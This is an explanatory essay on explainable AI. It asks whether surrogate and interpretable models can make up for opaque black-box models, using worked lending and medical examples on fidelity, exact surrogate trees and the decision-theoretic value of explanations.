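# Whether explanations from interpretable models can make up for black-box AI, and whether higher stakes call for more explanation

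## Black boxes, interpretable models and what an explanation is for

Explainable artificial intelligence is the field that tries to make the outputs of automated systems understandable to people. Much of it concerns machine-learning models, which are procedures that a computer fits to past cases and then applies to new ones. Banks, hospitals and employers use these models for advice on loans, diagnoses and job applications, but many are so complex that even their engineers cannot say how they produced a particular output. One remedy is to explain the output with a second, simpler model that people can understand. Researchers disagree about how far this makes up for not understanding the first model, and about whether explanation is needed more when a wrong decision would do more harm.

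Suppose a bank fits a model to records of past borrowers that show their income, debts, years in work and missed payments, and whether they repaid. When a new applicant fills in the form, the model outputs only "refuse", and neither she nor the loan officer can find out why.

The bank has a black-box model, which means a model whose path from input to output people cannot follow, because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. An interpretable model is simple enough for people to read directly. For the same bank it could be a rule list, which the reader works through from the top until a line applies. With made-up cut-offs, it might run:

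1. If the applicant missed two or more payments in the past year, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if debt payments take more than 45% of her income, refuse.
3. Otherwise, approve.

It could also be a small linear score, which adds up points. Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, work through an example for credit-card default:

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| High use of available credit | 5 |
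| Short time in employment | 3 |
| Low age | 1 |

The lender flags anyone with 6 points or more. An applicant who uses much of her credit and has not been employed for long, but is not young, scores 5 + 3 + 0 = 8, so the lender flags her. She can see that with longer employment she would have scored 5 and passed. The points come from a formula that multiplies the three features together, each raised to a power (1.4, −0.9 and −0.4). The strongest feature gets 5 points and the others get points in proportion, so short employment gets 5 × 0.9 / 1.4, or about 3.2, which rounds to 3. Some scores also come with a table that converts points into probabilities. *FasterRisk* (2022) gives a seven-line score for loan default, built on data from the credit-scoring company FICO, in which a total of −4 points means a risk of 8.0%, 0 points means 26.0% and 10 points means 92.0%.

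A model with a simple form can still be hard to read. Before any pruning, one loan-default equation in the study by Lumadjeng and colleagues multiplies forty-two features together, and hardly anyone could use it even though all of it is visible. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, treat opacity as a spectrum that depends on the viewer. A decision tree, a branching series of questions, is transparent at any size, but people can take in only a small one, and even then they need to know how to read it. Users tend to assume the feature at the top of the tree is the most important, but it may not be.

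### Too complex, or secret

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) distinguishes functions that are too complicated for any human to comprehend from functions that are merely proprietary. The two problems need different remedies. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, is merely proprietary: its documentation indicates that people could read the model if the company published it. Disclosure would be enough for a bank's secret ten-line scorecard, with no need for a second model to explain it, but would do little for a neural network with millions of parameters.

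People also confuse black boxes with interpretable models, sometimes when it suits them. Officials blamed a "very complex algorithm" for their allocation of Covid-19 vaccines, which put administrators ahead of frontline health workers. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) point out in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* that the algorithm was a fairly simple hand-coded formula.

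### What opacity takes away

When a bank's lending model is a black box, the applicant, the loan officer, the regulator and the bank's own analysts lose different things.

Black-box models make mistakes in the input data harder to spot. Buchholz (2022), in *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a woman who believes that a bank refused her loan because her salary is too low, when the real cause is two transposed digits in the salary on her application. With a points score, the loan officer could redo the sum and find the wrong entry. Such errors are common on long forms. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs, and Rudin calculates that if people mistype 1% of them, more than half of all forms contain at least one error (about 73%, if the errors are independent). Yet "your salary was too low" would be an accurate account of the bank's model, and the applicant could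 find the typing error only if she also saw the salary that was entered.

An applicant who thinks the refusal is wrong also needs grounds for contesting it. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) define contestability as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that someone revoke a decision. A bare "refuse" gives her no such information, and *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) makes the same point about rejected job candidates.

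The standard explanation methods give only limited help with this. A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the inputs that would have flipped the output ("with $5,000 more income, you would have got the loan"). LIME fits a simple linear formula to the model's behaviour around one applicant, and Anchors searches for a short rule that nearly always gives the same output for cases close to hers. Suppose LIME shows that asking for a larger loan raises the chance of approval, which looks absurd. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) proves that such a conflict with common sense, even when common sense is correct, establishes at most that the model errs somewhere near her case, so the refusal may still be right. The paper finds better grounds for contesting the refusal in wrong data about the applicant, in equally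 good models that disagree about her, and in relevant evidence that the model never received.

These two papers differ partly because they set different standards. Freiesleben and colleagues want enough information to overturn a decision, and they leave aside objections to the lender's own norms. Huang and Grote want only enough to trigger a review, and a counterfactual such as "had you been white, you would have got an interview" can meet that standard on its own.

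Auditing for bias concerns many applicants at once. In the three-line score above, anyone can see that low age adds a point, and a little arithmetic shows that a person with high credit use and long employment scores 5 and passes if older, but scores 6 and fails if young. With a black box, an auditor has to find this out by changing inputs and watching outputs. Huang and Grote note that one applicant's counterfactual does not prove discrimination against a whole group, and that a model that performs equally well across groups may still discriminate against an individual. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), which deals with AI in the public sector, likewise separates whether one decision is acceptable from whether the authority can justify running the system at all.

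The remaining loss is knowledge. If the bank's model predicts default better than its loan officers do, they would like to learn which patterns its predictions rely on. When Rudin worked on predicting electrical grid failures in New York City, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team made larger gains by interpreting the results, correcting the data and discarding false assumptions about where the data came from. Nussberger and colleagues borrow the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's phrase "intellectual debt" for answers that people gain by giving up understanding. Applicants also want practical knowledge of what to change before they apply again, which researchers call recourse.

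An explanation can restore one of these things without restoring another. Advice for next time has to name something the applicant can change, such as her debts, while a claim of discrimination usually rests on something she cannot easily change, such as her race or age. Huang and Grote conclude that no single counterfactual can be expected to serve both purposes. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) describes a rejected applicant who receives a list of the 100 most important features, when an extra $200 of income would have got her accepted. The same list might be of some use to an analyst at the bank.

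Each purpose also needs its own measure of success. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) scores a debugging task by the repaired model's accuracy on test data, and an auditing task by whether the researcher correctly identifies the bias in the training data. Buchholz's general rule is that a method should be judged by what it is meant to explain, to whom, and why. We therefore can't say whether an explanation offsets a model's opacity until someone specifies the explanation's purpose.

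### Where the interpretable model goes

An interpretable model can supply an explanation in three ways while the black box stays in use. First, it can imitate the black box. The bank trains a rule list to reproduce the outputs of its loan model and reads the list as an account of them. Such an imitation is called a surrogate model, and its fidelity is the share of cases on which the two models agree. This explanation is post-hoc, meaning that a separate method produces it after the black box is trained, and it describes a different model from the one that made the decision. Second, the interpretable model can replace the black box on some cases. In a hybrid model, the rule list decides the simple applications and the black box decides the rest, so only applicants in the first group get the actual reason for their decision. Coverage is the share of applications that the rule list decides.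 Third, the interpretable model can be one stage of the system. A concept bottleneck model first detects features that people have names for, such as "stable income" or "rising debts" in bank statements, and then predicts from those features alone. The loan officer can read the second step, but the first may still be a black box.

The fourth option is to drop the black box altogether. Rudin argues for this wherever the stakes are high, because simple and complex models often perform about equally well on structured data with meaningful features. Lending data are of this kind, and *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) describes an interpretable model, built for a competition, that was no less accurate than a black box. The vast majority of entrants had built black boxes and explained them. The model's accuracy is good evidence that interpretable models can replace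 black boxes for loan tables, but weaker evidence for scans or free text. Rudin concedes that interpretable models take more computation and expertise to build, and that a company that charges for each prediction could lose its income once anyone can calculate the predictions.

### Relying too much and too little

A loan officer who makes the final decision has to judge how much weight to give a system's advice. Overreliance means accepting wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice. Trust calibration is how closely people's willingness to trust or follow a system matches how often it is right.

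Suppose the model advises on ten applications, to approve or refuse, and is right about seven of them.

| Loan officer | Right advice accepted (of 7) | Wrong advice accepted (of 3) | Correct decisions (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows all ten | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Follows seven, badly chosen | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Follows the right seven | 7 | 0 | 10 |

The officer in the middle row follows the model 70% of the time, which matches how often the model is right. But this officer still overrelies twice and underrelies twice, and does worse than one who always follows the model. A useful explanation here has to help people tell good advice from bad in each case.

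Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues (2020), in *Should We Trust (X)AI?*, call calibrating trust a central task of the field. Most of the studies they reviewed simply asked participants to rate how trustworthy a system was. These ratings may not match how people act on the system's advice, so it matters which of the two an experiment measured.

### What counts as high stakes

Stakes, or task criticality, are how much harm a wrong decision does. Difficulty is how hard it is to decide correctly. Whether to grant a $300 overdraft to someone with no credit history is difficult to decide, but a mistake would do little harm. A $300,000 mortgage for a couple with ample savings and secure jobs may be easy to decide, but they could lose a home if the decision is wrong. Sperrle and colleagues also distinguish severity from the number of people affected. For example, a bug that made smart speakers laugh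 at random reached many homes but harmed nobody. They cite earlier work suggesting that people accept recommendations more readily on complex tasks. If an experiment's high-stakes cases are also its hard ones, researchers could therefore mistake an effect of difficulty for an effect of stakes.

The arithmetic of lending shows the same separation. Chi and Birbil (2026), in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, train a points score to maximise net benefit, which for a given threshold is

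TP/N − (FP/N) × p/(1 − p).

TP is the number of defaulters the score correctly flags, FP is the number of good borrowers it wrongly flags, N is the number of borrowers, and p is the level of risk at which the lender starts to flag. At p = 20%, four wrongly flagged borrowers cancel out one correctly flagged defaulter. A lender can change p without making applicants harder to judge. But the formula includes only the relative cost of the two errors. If every loan grew tenfold and both errors became ten times as costly, p would stay the same even though the stakes had risen.

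Scarcity is also distinct from stakes. A bank that can fund only 100 subsidised loans must turn some sound applicants away, whether the loans are large or small. When Nussberger and colleagues surveyed real AI applications, almost all those that allocated something scarce also had high stakes. They therefore ran an experiment that varied scarcity and stakes independently, using cases such as vaccines, hiring and standby seats on flights.

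They also varied how far the AI acts alone, by describing the same system as either recommending to a human or deciding on the human's behalf. At the bank, either a loan officer reads "refuse" and thinks it over, or a computer sends the letter. The officer can over-rely on the model only in the first case. Huang and Grote observe that when a person has the final say, an applicant contesting the decision needs to know how that person used the model's output, which an explanation of the model does not cover.

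## What a surrogate model can and cannot guarantee

To build a surrogate, a bank has to be able to run its black-box model, but it does not have to see inside it. The work takes five steps:

1. Collect applications, either real ones from the files or artificial ones that a computer generates.
2. Run the black box on each application and record its output, "approve" or "refuse".
3. Fit a small decision tree, or a short linear formula, that predicts these outputs from the data in the applications.
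4. Run both models on applications that played no part in step 3.
5. Report the fidelity, the share on which the two outputs match.

The tree learns to predict the black box's output, not whether a borrower will repay. Its fidelity, which is how closely it matches the black box, is therefore different from its accuracy. A tree that perfectly copies a bad loan model has 100% fidelity and makes all of that model's mistakes.

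A larger tree can usually follow the black box more closely, but people find it harder to read. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, write the trade-off as a quantity to minimise:

L(g, h) + λR(g).

Here h is the black box and g is a candidate surrogate. L measures how far g departs from h, R measures how complicated g is, and λ sets how much that complexity counts against g. Suppose L is the share of mismatches and R is the number of leaves, the end points where a tree outputs a prediction. A tree with 4 leaves has 92% fidelity and a tree with 12 leaves has 95%. At λ = 0.005 the small tree scores 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10 and the large one 0.05 + 0.06 = 0.11, so the bank keeps the small one. At λ = 0.001 the scores are 0.084 and 0.062, so the bank keeps the large one. The bank has to choose λ itself, based on who will read the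 tree.

A tree like this is a global surrogate because it covers every applicant, while a local surrogate, such as LIME's formula, covers only applications similar to one applicant's. LIME generates many altered applications, runs the black box on them, and fits the formula to the outputs, giving more weight to applications that resemble hers.

The fidelity of a local surrogate depends heavily on the width of the neighbourhood. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, measured the typical gap between the probabilities from LIME's formula and those from the black box. For one classifier of wines, the gap was 0.009 in a very narrow neighbourhood and 0.652 at LIME's default width. The default grows with the number of features, and Shrestha and colleagues argue that it is too wide to count as local. Their method draws its samples from inside the neighbourhood and fits lines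 that can bend. It reduced the gap by about 65% on average compared with LIME, but in the wine example the gap was still 0.245 at the default width.

### Where the mismatches fall

Suppose a black box decides 1,000 loan applications and its surrogate has 95% fidelity. The two models give different answers on 50 applications, but nobody can tell from the fidelity figure alone which 50 they are.

| Where the 50 mismatches fall | Black-box errors explained with a different answer (of 100) | Surrogate's own accuracy |
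|---|---|---|
| All on the black box's errors | 50 | 95% |
| Spread evenly | 5 | 86% |
| All on its correct decisions | 0 | 85% |

In the worst case, the surrogate explains a different answer for half of the black box's errors. For example, the bank refuses a good borrower, but the surrogate's reasoning leads to "approve". In this worst case, the surrogate would be more accurate than the model it is supposed to explain, because with only two possible answers, it is right whenever it disagrees with a wrong black box. At 90% fidelity, the two models would disagree on 100 cases, which could include all of the black box's errors.

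Applicants contest wrong decisions and auditors look for them, so average fidelity can be a poor guide to how useful the explanations are. The bank could measure fidelity separately on past decisions it knows were wrong. It could also report fidelity for each leaf of the tree, an option *ReasonX* (2026) describes. If 40 of the 50 mismatches are in a leaf that covers 100 applicants, fidelity is 60% for those applicants and almost 99% for everyone else.

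The bank can also run both models on each new application and withhold the explanation when their answers differ. This prevents the surrogate from explaining an answer that the black box didn't give, but it leaves some applicants without an explanation, possibly including many whom the black box has treated wrongly. A hybrid model avoids this problem in the cases its rules decide.

### The same answer for a different reason

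Comparing a surrogate's outputs with the black box's on real applications does not reliably show whether the two reach their answers in the same way. Suppose the law forbids a bank to use age, but its black box refuses everyone under 25. Of 1,000 applicants, 200 are under 25, and 190 of these have worked for less than three years, as have 20 of the 800 older applicants. A surrogate with the single rule "refuse anyone with less than three years in work" differs from the black box on 10 younger and 20 older applicants, which gives it 97% fidelity. Anyone who reads the rule will conclude that the bank looks at employment history. The computer scientists Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani deliberately built misleading explanations of this kind to test whether they would lead users to trust a biased model.

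A surrogate can also wrongly suggest that a model depends on a particular variable. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the courts' COMPAS scores and found that race helped to predict them even after allowing for age and criminal history. It concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and that race is correlated with both age and criminal history in the data. A linear model could therefore give weight to race only because it cannot capture the nonlinear way COMPAS uses age. Rudin's objection concerns how COMPAS calculates its scores and does not show that they are fair.

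To tell which of the two possible reasons is right in the loan example, an auditor has to test the black box on kinds of applicants who may be rare in the files. She could take an applicant with two years in work, change the age from 24 to 26, leave everything else alone and see whether the decision changes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) builds this idea into its definition of a good surrogate, which scores surrogates on a chosen set of questions that can include the effect of deliberately changing one thing. When several surrogates do equally well, the paper argues that a method should report all of them instead of picking one arbitrarily. In the loan example, an auditor with only a few matching cases would receive both the age rule and the employment rule, and would know that she still had to find out which was right.

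### A close copy can be a poor predictor

People also use surrogates to learn about the world, for instance about what makes borrowers default. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, tested whether a surrogate that follows a neural network closely also keeps what makes the network a good predictor. The networks in the study predicted amounts, not categories, so Eshbaugh could not count matching answers and defined a linearity score instead:

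linearity score = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x)).

f is the network, and g is the linear formula that comes closest to its outputs. The numerator is the average squared gap between their outputs, and the denominator is how much the network's outputs vary. A score of 1 means the formula reproduces the network exactly, and a score of 0 means it does no better than always giving the network's average output. The usual measure of predictive accuracy, R², has the same form but compares predictions with the true values.

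Eshbaugh began with an artificial task in which the true curve was x·sin(x) plus some noise. The network learned it well (R² of 0.98), no straight line could follow it, and the score was −0.01, as it should have been. The second task was to predict medical insurance costs. There the linear surrogate tracked the network closely, with a score of 0.92, but it predicted the actual costs worse than the network did and also worse than an ordinary linear model trained on the costs themselves:

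| Model | R² on actual insurance costs |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear model trained on the costs | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate trained on the network | 0.67 |

Part of this result follows from the mathematics. On the same data, no linear surrogate can beat the best linear model, so it loses whatever the network gained by being nonlinear. The drop from 0.78 to 0.67 is harder to explain. If both formulas were the best linear fits on the same data, a linear pattern would account for 0.11 of the 0.13 that the network leaves unexplained, and adding a linear correction to the network would raise its R² to about 0.98. A well-trained network should already have captured most of that pattern, so some of the gap probably comes from how the experiment trained or tested the models.

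The third task used house prices in California. Eshbaugh trained the models on the middle 80% of the income range and also tested them on the poorest and richest tenths. The linearity score was about 0.65 in both the middle range and the richest tenth. The surrogate's typical error was larger than the network's by 0.199 in the middle range, but smaller by 0.086 in the richest tenth, because the network was much less accurate there. A surrogate's fidelity therefore doesn't determine whether it is more accurate than the network. In the poorest tenth the score fell to 0.29, so a surrogate that describes a model well for most people may describe it badly for a particular group.

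An auditor can still use a surrogate to find out what the network does. But an analyst shouldn't read the surrogate's coefficients as facts about insurance costs, and a company that wants a linear model should train one on the real costs instead of replacing the network with its surrogate.

### Rudin's dilemma and the reply from idealised models

Rudin argues that a surrogate that always matches the black box makes the black box unnecessary, because the surrogate could be used instead. A surrogate that matches it only 90% of the time gives wrong explanations in a tenth of cases. People who cannot tell which explanations are wrong cannot trust the explanations, and so, Rudin concludes, they cannot trust the black box either.

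The argument about imperfect surrogates is weak when a surrogate's only fault is that it gives a different answer from the black-box model, because the bank can find those cases by running both models. It is much stronger when the surrogate gives the same answer for the wrong reason, as in the example of age and employment.

Philosophers of science also reply that scientists learn a great deal from models they know to be false. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that do not attract one another, yet it helps an engineer understand why pressure rises in a heated tank. The philosopher Will Fleisher applies this to explanation methods such as LIME, which he regards as idealised models of the black box. On this view, LIME's formula can be useful because it leaves out most of the black box. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) describes the underlying dispute. Factivists hold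 that real understanding requires a completely true explanation, and treat simplifications only as useful tools. Non-factivists hold that an approximate model can also provide such understanding, and the paper defends this view for approximations with carefully drawn limits.

Defenders of surrogates promise different kinds of understanding. Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020), notes that many post-hoc methods never open the black box and so offer only a functional account, which covers what the model does but not how. He thinks this differs greatly from what people gain from an interpretable model. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) similarly distinguishes how a model behaves from how it functions internally. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) argues against harsher critics, who it reports have called such explanations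 mere rationalisations that placate doctors.

The comparison with physics supports the use of surrogates only up to a point. Engineers know roughly where the gas law becomes inaccurate, at high pressures and low temperatures, and they stop using it there. A loan officer who receives a LIME formula usually isn't told where it stops matching the loan model. The comparison would be much more convincing for a surrogate with stated limits, such as "matches the loan model for 98% of salaried applicants but only 70% of the self-employed". An analyst could learn a good deal from that surrogate about how the bank treats salaried applicants, but a self-employed applicant could not rely on it to explain her own refusal.

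Rudin would accept some of this, but she proposes calling surrogate models "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations, because they show how a black box's outputs vary with the features. This is close to what Páez means by a functional account. The remaining disagreement is about whether to present a summary to someone as the reason for a decision about them.

Emily Sullivan, another philosopher, uses idealisation to defend a different claim, about understanding the world rather than the model. She argues that scientists can learn about a phenomenon from an opaque model if they have enough evidence connecting the two. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that an accurate model and a faithful explanation do not supply that evidence. Scientists check accuracy by comparing the model's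 predictions with what happened, and faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the model. Even perfect results on both checks would not show whether the model reaches its predictions in the way that the world produces the outcomes.

For example, a bank's model might predict default very well, and a faithful explanation might show that it relies on the hour at which people apply. That would not mean that applying at night causes default. Oh and Jin allow that such a finding can become a hypothesis worth testing, but only once researchers draw on something outside the model, such as an existing theory or an experiment. Their argument applies equally to Rudin's alternative. A points score that used the hour of application would show exactly how it reached its predictions, but it would reveal just as little about causes.

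### Surrogates proved equivalent to the original

The other half of the dilemma, that a perfect surrogate makes the black box unnecessary, assumes that people could read the surrogate. Researchers can now test this assumption in some cases by building a perfect surrogate.

Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, start from a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, and construct one tree that gives the same answer on every possible input. The forest's questions ("is income above $30,000?") cut the space of possible applicants into boxes, and inside each box the forest's answer never changes. The algorithm looks for the shallowest tree that reproduces the answers in all the boxes. For any region made up of boxes, the depth it needs is

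- 0, if the forest gives the same answer in every box of the region;
- otherwise 1 + max(depth of one part, depth of the other part), for the cut that makes this number smallest.

The algorithm applies the rule to smaller and smaller regions and stores each result so that it never solves the same region twice. Other versions look for the tree with the fewest leaves. The problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that stays fast on all large cases, and even checking whether a given tree matches a forest is NP-hard. Vidal and colleagues therefore worked with small forests of ten trees, each at most three questions deep. These are average results for four of their six datasets:

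| Data | Leaves in the whole forest | Fewest leaves in an exact tree | Leaves after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applicants (FICO) | 47 | 39 | 16 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 47 | 37 | 31 |
| Diabetes | 54 | 170 | 79 |
| Breast cancer | 61 | 890 | 36 |

Rudin's reasoning holds up fairly well for the loan data, where a lender could replace the forest with the 39-leaf tree without changing any decision. For breast cancer, the smallest tree that matches the forest exactly has 890 leaves. Hardly anyone could take that in, so the tree does not make the black box unnecessary for a reader who wants to understand the whole model. It still has some use for a doctor asking about one patient, who has to follow only one path through it. This tree is about 18 questions deep, and another exact tree, with more leaves, is only 12 or 13 deep. *PACE* (2026), a later paper on compressing such ensembles,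 also warns that exact trees may stay very large in practice.

An exact tree also rules out hidden dependence on any feature the tree does not use. If a tree matches the black box on every possible input without using age, then the black box's answer cannot depend on the age someone enters. It may still depend on features correlated with age.

Pruning gives up this guarantee. Vidal and colleagues took the shallowest exact trees and removed branches that no training case had reached, some of which describe impossible people, such as pregnant men. The trees became much smaller, while accuracy fell only from 95.3% to 94.6% for breast cancer and stayed at 69.7% for loans. But the empty branches can also describe people who are merely rare. If the bank's files left out the 30 applicants on whom the age rule and the employment rule differ, both rules would match the black box on every remaining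 case. Vidal and Ferry discuss restricted equivalence, in which a surrogate has to match the original only on plausible inputs. This makes exact surrogates easier to find, but someone has to decide which inputs are plausible.

The problem of size is worse for neural networks. In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) convert a network into an exactly equivalent tree. Many networks consist of units that are either on or off, and for any given combination of these states the whole network reduces to a linear formula. Each branching point in the tree therefore tests whether a unit is on, and each leaf holds a formula. But a typical test is whether a weighted sum of many features exceeds zero, and Monke and colleagues concede that people may find the trees too complex to understand. They therefore use the tree to calculate how much each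 feature matters. LIME and SHAP, another popular scoring method, gave different results, and in test cases where the right answer was known, only the exact method produced it. However, researchers define "importance" in several ways, and Monke and colleagues acknowledge that such a comparison may favour the definition its designers prefer.

For language models, researchers have so far proved equivalence only for small parts of a model and over narrow sets of inputs. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead calculates a limit on how far the outputs of one layer and the readable component meant to replace it can differ for any input close to a given sentence, such as a version with synonyms. This guarantee is weaker than equivalence but stronger than average fidelity, since it covers the worst case among those inputs.

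In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) wrote short programs to explain how parts of a language model choose a closing bracket or quotation mark. Both programs matched on 100% of the examples used to select them. Somani then compared each program with a small network standing in for the language model, using a solver, which is software that either finds an input on which two models differ or proves that there is none. The solver proved the bracket program correct over the whole stated domain, but it found a three-symbol input on which the quotation program gave a double mark and the stand-in gave a single one. The quotation program was therefore a wrong explanation despite its perfect match on the examples. The bracket proof applies to the language model itself only to the extent that the stand-in matches it.

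In a larger experiment, Somani built a short program into a network about the size of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. The solver verified that the resulting circuit chose the right quotation mark on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list. Somani also switched off the two components of the original network that had seemed to do this job. That network still chose correctly on 1,256 of the prompts, because it had a second route to the same answers. The proof therefore holds for the rebuilt network on those prompts, but it does not establish how the original network chose.

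## Why higher stakes might, or might not, call for more explanation

Many people think that a model needs more explanation when its mistakes do more harm. They usually argue that a worse mistake justifies doing more to prevent it, and that explanations help people prevent mistakes. The first premise is hard to dispute, but whether the second holds depends on the explanation. Even a surrogate model that provably matches its black box may not help the people who read it make better decisions.

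### What an explanation is worth

*Explanations are a Means to an End* uses decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, to measure the value of an explanation. A researcher lists the possible states of the world, their probabilities, and the decision-maker's options, then assigns a score, called a utility, to each option in each state. In the paper's main example, a doctor decides whether to take a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and doing nothing scores 0.5 either way, so the doctor should take a biopsy only if the patient is more likely than not to have the disease.

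The paper then defines three values. Two of them involve an ideal agent, who knows how every piece of information relates to the state and always chooses the best action.

- **Theoretic value** is how much better the ideal agent does with the details of each case than with only the overall frequency of the disease.
- **Human-complementary value** is how much better the ideal agent does with those details than with only the decisions that people make unaided. It measures what people are not already using.
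- **Behavioural value** is how much better real people do when they receive the explanation.

In the biopsy example, which uses hospital records and chest X-rays, the theoretic value is about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the ideal agent's score without the details.

An ideal agent who already has the details gains nothing from the explanation itself, because a computer calculates it from those details and the model's output. Anyone who expects explanations to help is therefore assuming that people fail to use information they already have. This is often a fair assumption. A loan officer, for example, may overlook a missed payment in a long file until an explanation points to it. She can also check whether the stated grounds fit what she knows about borrowers. Someone who knows nothing about borrowers or the model has no basis for judging either the advice or its explanation.

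The paper applies these measures to two earlier experiments in which people received a model's prediction, with or without an explanation. In one, they judged whether hotel reviews were fake, and in the other, they judged whether book and beer reviews were positive.

| Task | Explanation | Change in share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | Highlights on the ten words with most weight | +0.10 |
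| Fake hotel reviews | Two similar reviews | +0.08 |
| Fake hotel reviews | Highlights on ten random words | +0.07 |
| Opinions of books | Four kinds | 0.00 to +0.01 |
| Opinions of beers | Four kinds | −0.02 to 0.00 |

People were poor at spotting fake reviews on their own, so they had much to gain. But they could already tell whether a review was positive, and most of the explanations added almost nothing to what their own decisions already reflected. The researchers could have predicted this by first testing people without explanations.

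The result with random highlights is the hardest to attribute to the content of explanations. People improved by 7 percentage points even though the highlights revealed nothing about how the model worked. The highlights may simply have made people follow the model more often, which helps anyone whose judgement is worse than the model's.

Both experiments counted only right and wrong answers, so they did not vary the stakes. It follows from the definitions, however, that if every utility became ten times as large and people went on deciding as before, all three values would also become ten times as large, including any negative ones. Changing the relative severity of the two errors, by contrast, can alter which explanation is best. Doctors may, for example, treat a missed disease as worse in a young patient than in an old one. Where nobody can settle how severe each error is, the paper proposes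 calculating the theoretic value under many different weightings and reporting the lowest result.

### A worked example with made-up numbers

The following model is only an illustration. A loan officer receives advice that is right with probability a, and without an explanation she always accepts it. With an explanation, she rejects a share d of the wrong advice and a share f of the right advice. Whenever she rejects advice she decides for herself, and is right with probability h. Each error costs L, and reading each explanation costs k. Her net gain per application is

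L[(1 − a)dh − af(1 − h)] − k.

The first term in the brackets is the errors she avoids, and the second is the new errors she makes by rejecting good advice. Suppose the advice is right 90% of the time and her own judgement is right 80% of the time. Out of 1,000 applications, the advice is right for 900 and wrong for 100.

| | Explanation A (d = 0.5, f = 0.1) | Explanation B (d = 0.2, f = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
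| Wrong advice rejected | 50 | 20 |
| Errors avoided | 40 | 16 |
| Right advice rejected | 90 | 90 |
| New errors | 18 | 18 |
| Change in errors | 22 fewer | 2 more |
| Net gain per application | 0.022L − k | −0.002L − k |

Suppose reading an explanation takes $2 of the officer's time. If an error costs $50, neither explanation is worth reading, because reading A loses $0.90 per application and reading B loses $2.10. If an error costs $10,000, reading A gains $218 per application, but reading B loses $22. Higher stakes make an explanation more valuable if it helps the officer tell right advice from wrong, and more harmful if it doesn't.

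A higher L can make explanation A worth the time it takes, but it cannot make B useful. An explanation reduces errors only if d/f is greater than a(1 − h)/[(1 − a)h], which is 2.25 here, so the officer must reject wrong advice more than 2.25 times as often as right advice. This threshold rises with the accuracy of the advice, so an explanation that reduces errors with a mediocre system can increase them with an excellent one. If the advice were right 99% of the time, the threshold would be almost 25, and explanation A would avoid 4 errors per 1,000 applications while adding about 20.

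Explanations have had both good and bad results in practice. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* describes an experiment in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays. They were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when they saw which areas had most influenced the model than when they saw only its output. They became more likely to follow the model when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong, which is what a high d and a low f mean. The paper also cites research in which people given an explanation did worse than those given none.

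One of the formula's strong assumptions is that the officer accepts all advice when she has no explanation. Suppose instead that she rejects 40% of all advice, good or bad, and that her own judgement is right only 55% of the time. An explanation that lowered her rejection rate to 20% would raise her accuracy by 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.55), or 7 percentage points, without helping her tell good advice from bad. The random highlights may have worked this way.

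The formula also assumes that the officer is as accurate on the cases the model gets wrong as on the others, but those cases may be hard for everyone. If she were right only half the time on them, explanation A would reduce errors by 7 per 1,000 instead of 22.

Finally, d, f and k may change with the stakes. People may read more carefully when an error would do more harm, and Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues have tested the idea that people weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefit. If reading more carefully raised d from 0.2 to 0.5, explanation B would become as good as A. But in an emergency, reading also delays treatment, and the delay does more harm when more is at stake. If that harm equaled 3% of L, it would exceed explanation A's gain of 2.2%, however large L became.

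### Whether proven accuracy is enough

Some ethicists think high stakes favour accuracy over explanation. In *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Alex John London argues that health professionals overrate their own judgement and underrate statistical methods, and that this matters especially because lives depend on their decisions. He also points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain. If patients mainly need the right treatment or diagnosis, a hospital that chooses a less accurate model because people can understand it will miss diseases it could have found. London argues that a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice" unless something offsets this risk.

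Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend part of this view with what they call computational reliabilism. On this theory, people are justified in believing a system's results if the process that produces them is reliable. They do not need to follow the process. The evidence for reliability can come from four sources:

1. tests against known solutions and experimental data;
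2. checks that a result doesn't merely reflect a quirk of the model;
3. the record of earlier successes and failures;
4. the judgement of experts.

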